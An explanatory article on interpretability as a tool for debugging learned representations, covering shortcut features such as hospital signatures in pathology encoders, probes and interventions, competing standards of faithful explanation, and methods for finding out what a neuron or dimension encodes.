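# Interpretability for debugging learned representations, and what makes an explanation faithful

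## What a learned representation is and why people try to read it

A learned representation is the list of numbers that a trained neural network computes for an input such as a photograph or a sentence. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 values and leaves it as perhaps two thousand. Later steps, such as naming the animal in the picture or finding similar pictures, use those two thousand numbers instead of the pixels. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number stands for. So when a system built on the numbers fails, the cause may lie in numbers whose meaning nobody knows. Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and part of it involves reading representations to find and fix such faults. Much of the work goes into checking these readings, because a reading can convince everyone who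 looks at it and still be wrong.

### From an input to a vector

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a representation for later use. It is a function *f* that maps an input *x* to a representation *h* = *f*(*x*), a vector of *d* numbers. Each of the *d* coordinates is a dimension, the output of one neuron. Its value on a particular input is its activation. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, such as twice the fifth minus the ninth, and it may have a meaning that no single dimension has. Representations typically have a few thousand dimensions. One widely used image encoder from 2020 produces 2,048 numbers per picture, and the much larger DINOv3-7B, which *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) applies to X-rays, produces 4,096.

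Text goes through the same kind of conversion. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. The text encoder splits a sentence into word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000, passes them through twelve layers, and uses the top layer's activations at the end of the sentence as the vector for the whole sentence.

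Much of the information in a representation is in the distances between vectors. If two photographs of garbage trucks get vectors that point in nearly the same direction, they count as similar for every later purpose, whatever the reason. The usual measure is cosine similarity, sim(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

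### Training without labels

Most large encoders learn by self-supervision, which means their training task is built from the data without human labels. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training a network to predict a hidden word in a sentence from the words around it.

For images, a common recipe pulls two altered views of one picture together. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, called their version SimCLR. They take a batch of *N* images and alter each one twice at random, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it, which yields 2*N* views. The encoder turns every view into a vector *h*, and a small extra network turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*. For a view *i* and its partner *j*, the loss (the quantity that training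 tries to make small) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other views in the batch and τ is a constant that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the two views of one picture lie much closer to each other than to the views of any other picture. After training, Chen and colleagues throw the small extra network away and keep *h*.

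CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. A batch of *N* pairs has *N*² possible combinations of picture and caption. Training raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion comparisons.

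Neither recipe specifies species, diseases or anything else that a later user may care about. The vector comes to hold whatever helps to tell one image from another, or to pick out its caption. Chen and colleagues noticed early on that two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so a network could match them by colour histogram alone and solve the training task while representing very little about the objects. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut. They conjectured that networks do exploit this one, and distorted the colours to prevent it. Consistent with this, when they raised the distortion from an eighth of its standard strength to full strength, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the resulting vectors rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change slightly hurt a network trained with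 labels.

### One encoder, many classifiers

Many users of an encoder freeze its weights, run each of their own images through it once, store the resulting vectors, and train a small model on them. The simplest choice is a linear classifier. For each class *c*, it has a vector *w*<sub>*c*</sub>, with one weight per dimension of the representation *h*, and a constant *b*<sub>*c*</sub>. It computes the score *w*<sub>*c*</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>*c*</sub> for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only these weights and constants. A task that someone solves by training a further model on the representation is called a downstream task.

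Reusing a frozen encoder is appealing mostly because it requires little training. In the X-ray work with DINOv3-7B, the researchers trained about 2.1 million adjustable numbers and left the encoder's roughly seven billion unchanged. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training a classifier on stored vectors took a tenth of a second per dataset on average, and 4.5 seconds for a thousand-class problem with sixteen labelled images per class. Accuracy can remain high with this approach. A linear classifier on SimCLR's vectors matched a standard network trained with labels from the start, at 76.5% on the ImageNet benchmark, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports results at or above the state of the art on object detection and several other tasks with its encoder frozen.

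Reusing one model for many tasks also concentrates risk. Bommasani and colleagues, who coined the term foundation model for a broadly trained model that others adapt to many tasks, warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original. How strictly this holds depends on the defect. If the encoder gives two different inputs the same vector, every classifier on top of it must give them the same answer, however many labelled examples it is trained on. An encoder can also put unwanted information into the vector, in which case the damage depends on whether a later classifier uses it.

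In pathology, learned representations can capture information that has no medical meaning. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and the differences are visible in the images. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 encoders for tissue images and found that all of them were insufficiently robust to these differences. They attribute this to self-supervised training, which is built to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, simple classifiers could identify a sample's hospital from the encoders' vectors with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a downstream model confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital that the model had associated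 with healthy samples.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used a controlled experiment to test how information travels from encoder to classifier, which an anecdote of that kind does not establish. They trained classifiers on six frozen pathology encoders, using slides from two hospitals at a time, and varied the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from none to the strongest possible. They kept the number of training slides the same, and hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test slides. Accuracy fell as the association in the training slides grew, by a good deal in most combinations, although two encoders trained on images together with text held up well on one breast cancer dataset. Since the encoders never changed, the fall must come from what the classifiers took from the vectors. Hospital information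 in a representation can therefore cause errors when it helps a classifier predict the diagnosis in the training data for a particular task.

Average test accuracy is a poor way to detect this. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. An average can also hide errors on small groups. If 95% of the test images come from one hospital and a classifier gets 98% of those right, it can get only 60% of the remaining images right and still score 96% overall. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case, in which a classifier detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% balanced accuracy but gave false alarms on 40% of the COVID-negative images from one of its two data sources. An engineer who knows which groups to compare can find such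 a gap by counting the errors in each group. Reading the representation is attractive when nobody knows the groups in advance, or when the encoder is ready before the downstream tasks exist.

### Correlated, encoded, used

People often confuse three similar-sounding claims about a representation: that a dimension correlates with a property, that the representation encodes the property, and that the model uses it. Each claim needs different evidence.

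Correlation is the easiest relationship to observe. In *Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification using Discriminative Features*, Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues (2022) looked for dimensions whose activation was more than four standard deviations above the average of the vector. In SimCLR's representation, dimension 98 met this threshold on pictures with stripes, especially zebras. To support the interpretation that the dimension responds to stripes, they used heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image estimated to most affect a chosen activation or output. This evidence doesn't rule out that the dimension responds to something else zebra pictures share, such as dry grass. Kalibhat and colleagues also found that high activations on dimensions of this kind went together with correct classification, but they did not claim a causal link between the two.

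A representation encodes a property if one can recover the property from the whole vector. The standard evidence is a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the representation, like the hospital classifiers above. A property can be encoded even if no single dimension tracks it closely, for instance when it depends on the difference between two dimensions that mostly rise and fall together. The probe's power also has to be limited. The pixels of a photograph already contain everything needed to recognise the animal in it, so an engineer learns very little from knowing that some sufficiently powerful program could extract a property. An engineer learns more when a linear probe succeeds, because its weights pick out a direction along which the property varies.

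Even a perfect probe does not show whether anything downstream depends on the information it finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes detect correlations and can be trained successfully on activations that have no causal connection to the output. In a linear classifier, for example, moving the representation a distance *t* along a direction *v* changes the score of class *c* by *t*(*w*<sub>*c*</sub>·*v*). If *w*<sub>*c*</sub>·*v* is zero for every class, the classifier's answers do not depend on that direction, even if a probe can read the hospital from it without error. Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the representation made to see how the output changes. The result applies only to the downstream model tested. Another classifier trained on the same vectors may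 have weights that do pick up the hospital, so what an encoder encodes matters even when the current classifier ignores it.

This distinction determines where to look for a repair. Suppose a system that answers questions about pictures calls a red traffic light green. Either the representation never held the colour, and the encoder needs work, or it held the colour and the rest of the system failed to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens in two small open models, using questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in some 6,000 images. Their probe found the needed evidence inside the model for 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's. Because probes make mistakes in both directions, the researchers also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves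 when the evidence is made easier or harder to see. They then increased the models' attention to the region of the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which supports their diagnosis better than the probe's accuracy alone.

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly states how the model arrived at that output. Suppose a factory trains a classifier to sort photographs of mugs into sound and chipped. The classifier rejects a mug with a broken rim, and an engineer explains that a dimension that responds to broken rims led to the rejection. But staff had photographed the chipped mugs in the training set on a green repair mat, and the classifier responds to green. The engineer's explanation is plausible but not faithful. An explanation that mentioned the mat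 would be faithful, even if it sounded odd. Testing the classifier on a photograph of a sound mug on the green mat would quickly reveal the mistake, but only someone who had thought of the mat would run that test. Researchers disagree about exactly what faithfulness requires, and Sharkey and colleagues write that in practice it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible.

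### From a failure to a repair

Sharkey and colleagues describe the study of a network as a cycle: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, test the hypotheses, and go back if they fail. Debugging starts this cycle with a failure and ends it with a repair. Suppose an engineer finds that a classifier has labelled malignant tissue as normal. The engineer examines the representation and hypothesizes that it encodes the hospital and that the classifier uses this information. The engineer then tests the hypothesis, for example by training classifiers with and without an association between hospital and diagnosis, attempts a repair, and runs the test again. The second test matters because a repair can fail even when it addresses the diagnosed fault. After diagnosing this fault, Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard correction that estimates the shift and scale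 peculiar to each hospital and removes them from the vectors. They measured the result with a score that combines accuracy with its stability as hospital and diagnosis become more strongly associated. ComBat worsened the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, classifier type and dataset, possibly because it removed useful information along with the information about the hospital.

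## What an explanation must get right to be faithful

A repair based on a false explanation is likely to fail. If the engineer in the mug factory believes that broken rims cause the rejections, the obvious fix is to collect more photographs of them, but the classifier will keep responding to the green mat. It is not obvious, though, what makes an explanation true of the classifier. Researchers have proposed several standards, and an explanation can meet one and fail another.

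### Why approval is poor evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as accuracy to the model's reasoning process and argue that researchers should evaluate it separately from plausibility. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in their example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision. Developers train this component on justifications written by people, so it learns to produce text that people would find reasonable, but nothing in the training ties that text to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome there, because it gives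 the judge a reason to trust the prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation is good measures its plausibility. To judge its faithfulness, they would have to know how the model reached its output, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if they knew that, nobody would need the explanation. For the same reason, there are no known correct explanations to compare against. Researchers sometimes have annotators mark the part of each input that justifies the right answer instead, then score explanations on whether they cite the same part. In the mug factory, the annotators would mark the broken rim. An explanation that cited the rim would get full marks and one that cited the mat would get none, even if the model had relied on the mat. This comparison measures how well the explanation fits people's idea of the task, which is least informative when the model has gone wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg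 also cite 2019 work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts put too much trust in explanations.

Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and their decisions improve. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlights played no part in how the model reached its answer. Whether explanations help people is still worth measuring for its own sake.

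Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others. Measuring the degree of faithfulness requires something specific to compare the explanation with, and a network's "reasoning process" is too vague for that. More specific standards use the network's outputs, intermediate values or responses to interventions instead.

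### The same outputs

An explanation's outputs are the easiest thing to compare with the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it behavioural faithfulness when an explanation and the model produce the same outputs. If the explanation is a short list of rules, an engineer can run the rules and the model on the same inputs and count how often they agree. For explanations in words, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim to show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output.

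This standard permits any explanation that correctly predicts the network's outputs, whatever happens inside the network. It may be enough for someone who wants to predict the model's answers on familiar inputs, but it is weak. Suppose a network adds three digits from 0 to 9. There are only 1,000 possible inputs, so an engineer can list the network's output for each of them in a table. The table is a perfectly behaviourally faithful explanation, but it lists the outputs without doing the addition that produces them. The engineer cannot use it to work out what the network would do with the inputs 12, 3 and 5, or what would happen if one of the network's activations were changed.

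Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The lookup table is a counterexample, and so are the following small networks, which all output *a* + *b* + *c*.

| Network | Hidden activations | Output | Hidden activations for the inputs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | *a* + *b*, *c* | sum of both | 3, 3 |
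| Q | *a*, *b* + *c* | sum of both | 1, 5 |
| T | *a*, *b* + *c*, *a* + *b*, *c* | sum of the first two only | 1, 5, 3, 3 |

These networks give the same output on every possible input, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. The difference still matters to anyone reusing the hidden activations for a downstream task. A classifier that needs *a* + *b* can get it from P but not from Q, because *a* and *b* + *c* together do not determine *a* + *b*.

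The mug classifier shows a more practical weakness. If every chipped mug in the available photographs sits on the mat and no undamaged mug does, the rule "reject mugs with broken rims" agrees with the classifier 100% of the time, even though it is a false account of how the classifier decides.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify two further assumptions behind existing tests, and both have exceptions. The first, used in some tests, is that a model which decides similarly on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. But a classifier that responds to both rims and mats could reject one mug for its rim and a nearly identical one for its mat. The second, which heatmaps rely on, is that parts of an input contribute independently of each other. But in a review that calls a film "not good", the effect of "good" depends on "not".

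### The same intermediate steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stronger standard, explanatory faithfulness. They treat an explanation as an algorithm that someone could run, with its own intermediate values. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the explanation's values for layer *i*, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> the model's actual activations there. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of data to the extent that *s*<sub>*i*</sub> closely matches *x*<sub>*i*</sub> at every layer. The lookup table fails because it has no intermediate values. The explanation "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" passes for network P but fails for network Q. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, it gives the intermediate values 3 and 3, while Q has 1 and 5.

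Ayonrinde and Jaburi justify the standard by arguing that a network that performs well on new data has learned some structure. They conclude that its internal computation is already an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. On this view, an explanation has something definite to match. Whether only one explanation can match it is a separate dispute.

Requiring an explanation to match the network layer by layer is questionable, though. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that the number of layers is partly an engineering choice. A network can take several layers to complete one meaningful step or complete several steps in one layer, and researchers have found computations that run across layers. A correct explanation whose steps don't line up with the layers would fail a strict layer-by-layer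 comparison.

Their alternative, compositional faithfulness, applies to whatever parts an explanation divides the model into. Each part needs a description detailed enough for someone to rebuild what the part does. If part *k* computes the function *F*<sub>*k*</sub>, the explanation describes it as *E*<sub>*k*</sub>, and *G* is a procedure that turns descriptions back into functions, then the requirement, in simplified notation, is

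$$d\big(F_k,\; G(E_k)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every part } k$$

where *d* measures how far apart two functions are and ε is the error that the user is willing to accept. This rules out empty descriptions. "This part computes a mathematical function" is true of every part of every network, and nobody could rebuild a part from it. Gauderis and colleagues add that rebuilding every part also recovers the behaviour of the whole. That holds exactly when ε is zero. With a tolerance, errors can build up: if ten parts run one after another and each of the later nine doubles any error it receives, an error of 0.01 in the first part grows to about 5 at the output.

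Matching values can also mislead when a network computes the same thing in two ways. Suppose network T has four hidden activations but uses only the first two, and an explanation gives all four correctly but states that the network adds the third and fourth. The explanation's intermediate values match on every input, and so does its output, because the first two activations sum to (*a* + *b*) + *c* and the last two to *a* + (*b* + *c*). It is still wrong about which activations produce the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the causal structure of the explanation to match the model's, which would exclude this case, but comparing activations on ordinary inputs cannot detect the mismatch. Whether the formula of Gauderis and colleagues detects it depends on which activations *d* covers. The distance is zero if *d* covers only activations that T produces by itself, since both sums are then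 equal, but not if *d* also covers activations that an engineer has altered. Gauderis and colleagues make this choice explicit, and reserve the term "causally faithful" for explanations that hold up on interventional data.

### The same response to interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the response to interventions part of the definition. It describes the network *L* and the explanation *H* as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the others. The variables in *L* are inputs, activations and outputs. *H* has fewer variables, with meanings that people understand, such as "the sum of the first two digits". An intervention, written *X* ← *x* in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), sets the variables *X* to the values *x* and leaves the rules of all other variables unchanged.

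Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns a full set of values in the network into values for the explanation's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the explanation. Write *L*<sub>*i*</sub> for the network after intervention *i*, and Solve(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) for the values that all its variables then take. The explanation matches the network if, for every intervention *i* in the set under study,

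$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Changing the network, running it and translating the result into the explanation's terms must give the same values as translating the change, applying it to the explanation and running the explanation. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so this requirement also covers ordinary runs of the network.

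The most common test uses an interchange intervention, which takes an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. Let the explanation be *u* = *a* + *b* and output = *u* + *c*. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 9 as the source. In the source run, *u* is 9. Inserting it into the explanation's base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In network P, the first hidden activation stands for *u*. Changing it from 3 to 9 makes the network output 12, as the explanation predicts. In network T, the third hidden activation always equals *a* + *b*, and a probe would read the sum from it without error. Changing it from 3 to 9 has no effect, and T still outputs 6. In network Q, swapping the first activation gives 9, swapping the second gives 15 and swapping both gives 18, so none of these swaps gives 12.

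A full test repeats this for all pairs of base and source inputs, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires. Three digits give a million pairs. Large networks have far too many inputs for a full test and rarely match an explanation exactly, so in practice, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes, researchers aim for an approximate match. One measure of this is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the explanation give the same output. This share is 100% for P. For T, with *u* placed at the third activation, it is 6.7%, because the outputs agree only when the first two digits have the same sum in both inputs.

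Causal abstraction allows an explanation to leave out a great deal. A network might hold *a* + *b* along a direction that combines hundreds of neurons, and the explanation could still treat the sum as one variable. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover variables that share neurons, which earlier versions could not describe.

However, the standard has a loophole in the translation. Gauderis and colleagues summarise a 2025 objection by Sutter and colleagues that, without the assumption that networks store variables along linear directions, one can map any explanation onto any network. A sufficiently complicated translation can do the explanation's calculations itself, and the network then passes the test whatever it computes. The remedy is to restrict the translation, for the same reason that engineers limit the power of a probe. But the restriction assumes something about how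 the network stores information, and a network that stores it differently could fail the test even if the explanation is correct. An interchange intervention can also produce activations that no real input would. In network T, changing only the third activation breaks the equality between the two sums, which holds for every real input. A network may behave differently in such a state than it normally does.

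Despite these difficulties, the standard that best suits debugging is whether an explanation predicts how the network responds to interventions. A repair is itself an intervention, and an engineer wants to know its effect in advance. Of the small networks above, only P would respond as expected to a repair aimed at *a* + *b*.

### What it takes to represent something

Each activation has a clear meaning in the adding networks, but in a real encoder somebody has to work the meaning out, so an explanation can be wrong in another way. In a linear classifier, arithmetic can show that dimension 98 contributed 3.1 to the score for "zebra", but saying that stripes contributed 3.1 is a further claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state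 that carries the content, and the content, which is what the state is about. Researchers often use "feature" for both. An explanation that credits stripes is right about the vehicle but wrong about the content if dimension 98 in fact responds to dry grass.

Machine-learning researchers call any vector of activations a representation. Philosophers usually require more before they say that a state represents something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest sense, in which a state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate then represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. This sense suits many mathematical questions, but it doesn't settle exactly what a state represents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. They carry information about edges in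 the image, the boundaries of objects and texture, so in the broad sense they represent all three.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She means these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

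Her test for information is a probe that succeeds on new data. Her proposed test for use is an intervention that makes the property harder to read from the activations while leaving other properties alone. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an engineer removes the information about singular and plural and the model moves to 50% for each, that supports the claim that the model was using this information. If it moves to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the model still distinguishes singular from plural, and the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

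The difference between the information a model contains and the information it uses has affected research on lie detection. As Williams and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that probes could predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes generalised poorly, and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets and used interventions to test whether the activations influenced the model's outputs in the right way.

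The possibility of error is the least familiar of Harding's conditions and the one that matters most for explaining failures. Suppose a dimension responds to both broken rims and green mats. An engineer sees it respond to a sound mug on a green mat and concludes that it has misrepresented the mug as broken. But if a dimension represents whatever it carries information about, this one represents "broken rim or green mat", and its response was correct. Baker and colleagues make the same point about a brain area that responds to faces. People often see faces in electrical outlets, but if the area represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "face or outlet" and never makes a mistake. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the general distinction that a representation can be false, while information, in the sense of what one can learn from a thing's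 causal history, is always true.

To call the response a mistake, then, the engineer needs a reason to think the dimension is supposed to indicate broken rims. Baker and colleagues and Harding both look for that reason in the task. If the brain area serves to identify other people, responding to an outlet is an error. Error is harder to establish for an encoder trained without labels, because its training task may have been to match two views of one photograph, and a green mat helps with that. The response is then a mistake only for the factory's task, which came later. So the claim that an encoder misrepresents a mug is incomplete unless it specifies the downstream task, because the same dimension may be faulty for one task and sound for another.

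Harding's worked example shows how to test a claim of misrepresentation. In it, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check, one would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, keep its other properties the same, and see whether BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If the probes already classified it as a noun before the change, that would count against the explanation, and the fault would probably lie in how the rest of the model uses the information. Baker and colleagues call this misuse. Their example is a person who puts on prism glasses, which shift or flip the image, and reaches to the wrong side of an object. The visual system still carries the information about where the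 object is, but the movement doesn't account for the change.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with Harding's condition on information and largely with the one on use, but drops the requirement that a representation be capable of error. Harding includes that requirement because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. The paper objects that neither explains anything alone, so the criteria for deciding whether a state is a representation need not mention misrepresentation. This may be right about the criteria, but an engineer who blames an error on a misrepresentation is assuming that the state could have been correct, and still has to specify what would have made it correct.

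### Whether a simplified explanation can be faithful

Any explanation that a person can take in is far shorter than the network it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". If they are right, every useful explanation is strictly false, and it is hard to say how a good one differs from the engineer's story about broken rims.

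An explanation can leave out details without being wrong. For example, "Network P adds *a* and *b*, then adds *c*" omits how P is built but is true for every input. Geiger and colleagues define abstraction so that an explanation can discard detail and remain exact about what it keeps. This is rarely achievable for large networks, and explanations of them usually get some things wrong.

Scientists also use descriptions they know to be false, which philosophers call idealisations. For example, the standard formula for the time a pendulum of length *L* takes to swing back and forth is 2π√(*L*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance and the width of the swing. For a pendulum that swings ten degrees to each side, the true time is about 0.2% longer. Nobody timing a few swings with a stopwatch would notice the difference, but a clockmaker who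 relied on the formula would build a clock that loses nearly three minutes a day. The formula is equally false in both cases, but what it leaves out matters only for the clockmaker's question.

An explanation of a network can likewise simplify, as long as what it omits or distorts would not change the answer to the question at hand. Suppose a pathology classifier's scores depend on hundreds of directions, and an engineer attributes its errors at one hospital to the colour of the stain. This explanation ignores nearly everything in the network. It is good enough for choosing a repair if correcting the colour would remove the errors and the neglected directions would not bring them back, but not for predicting the classifier's exact score on a particular slide. The formula from Gauderis and colleagues allows for this by letting the user measure *d* over only the inputs that matter for a purpose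 and accept larger errors elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the right level of precision depends on the goal. Someone who has to guarantee a system's safety needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where one explanation treats a neuron's firing as a simple event and another explains the firing by channels that open and close in the cell's membrane.

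This reply has limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the things a mechanistic explanation mentions to be real rather than convenient fictions. A simplified account of the stain's effect can meet that requirement, but an account based on broken rims fails it if the classifier has no state that responds to them, however well the account predicts the outputs.

The choice of test inputs also matters, because in debugging the neglected cases are often the failures. The classifier discussed earlier gets 60% of the images right from hospitals that supply only 5% of the total. An explanation could miss every one of its errors at those hospitals, match it on every other image, and still agree with it on 98% of the images. Someone asking why the classifier fails at those hospitals needs to know the agreement on its errors there, which is zero.

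## Finding out what a dimension encodes

To find out whether dimension 98 responds to stripes or to dry grass, an engineer has to observe what activates it. They can look at the inputs that activate it most, have a language model describe those inputs, or start from a named property and train a probe to find that property. They also have to decide whether to interpret single dimensions or directions that combine many of them. For several years most researchers thought single dimensions were too muddled to be worth interpreting. A widely discussed essay disputed this in October 2026, and researchers still disagree.

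### The inputs that activate it most

The simplest procedure requires no labels and no hypothesis. The engineer runs the encoder on a large collection of images, sorts them by their activation on one dimension, and looks at the top twenty or so. One pass through the collection is enough for all the dimensions, since each run of the encoder produces all their activations. The top images can also reveal things nobody would have thought to look for. In the mug factory, an engineer who saw a green mat in all twenty would at least wonder about it. But all twenty would also show a chipped mug, and the engineer couldn't tell from the images whether the dimension encodes the mat or the chip, because the two always occur together in the collection.

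The top twenty images out of a million are also a tiny sample. A dimension that responds most strongly to zebras may respond half as strongly to fences, and fences may be far more common in the images that matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, had most of their influence on later computation when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If image encoders are similar, the top and bottom 3% of activations deserve the most attention, which is 30,000 images at each end. Examples drawn from across both ranges are a better guide than the top twenty.

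Instead of searching for an image, engineers can construct one by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to maximize the activation. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) say that such images are easy to interpret and to generate automatically, but warn that they can be misleading because some neurons respond strongly to very different things.

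Even a complete list of what activates a neuron leaves out its effect. In the language models discussed here, each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the representation that later layers receive. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined these vectors to find which words they promote. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix hacking with scripture if judged only by its inputs, but its output has the single function of promoting "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

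### Labels written by a language model

Reading examples by hand is slow. Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes to interpret each direction. At that rate, 2,048 dimensions would take 68 hours, and a dictionary of 100,000 directions would take well over a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, one model read passages and a neuron's activation on each word fragment, then wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on further passages, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

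The early results were poor. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, later said that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. But a neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning or because the describer missed that meaning.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Another model, acting as a judge, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, so a description such as "place names" could pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Their second test is stricter. They removed a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and substituted activations that the judge had estimated from the description alone. When the neuron's activation was strong, this undid 73% of the damage that such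 a substitution can undo. To score well, a description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires on each word fragment. Labels also need controls against chance, because it is easy to produce a fluent description for almost any set of examples.

### Training a probe for a named property

An engineer who already has a property in mind can search the whole vector for it. The engineer labels some inputs, say *y*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 for a chipped mug and 0 for a sound one, and computes the representation *h*<sub>*i*</sub> of each. A linear probe computes a score *w*·*h*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*, as any linear classifier does, and turns it into a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that input *i* has the property. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise

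$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to chipped mugs and low ones to intact mugs. The engineer then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs that were not used to train it.

A probe can detect a property that nobody would notice in the images that most strongly activate any single dimension, but only if someone thought to test for it.

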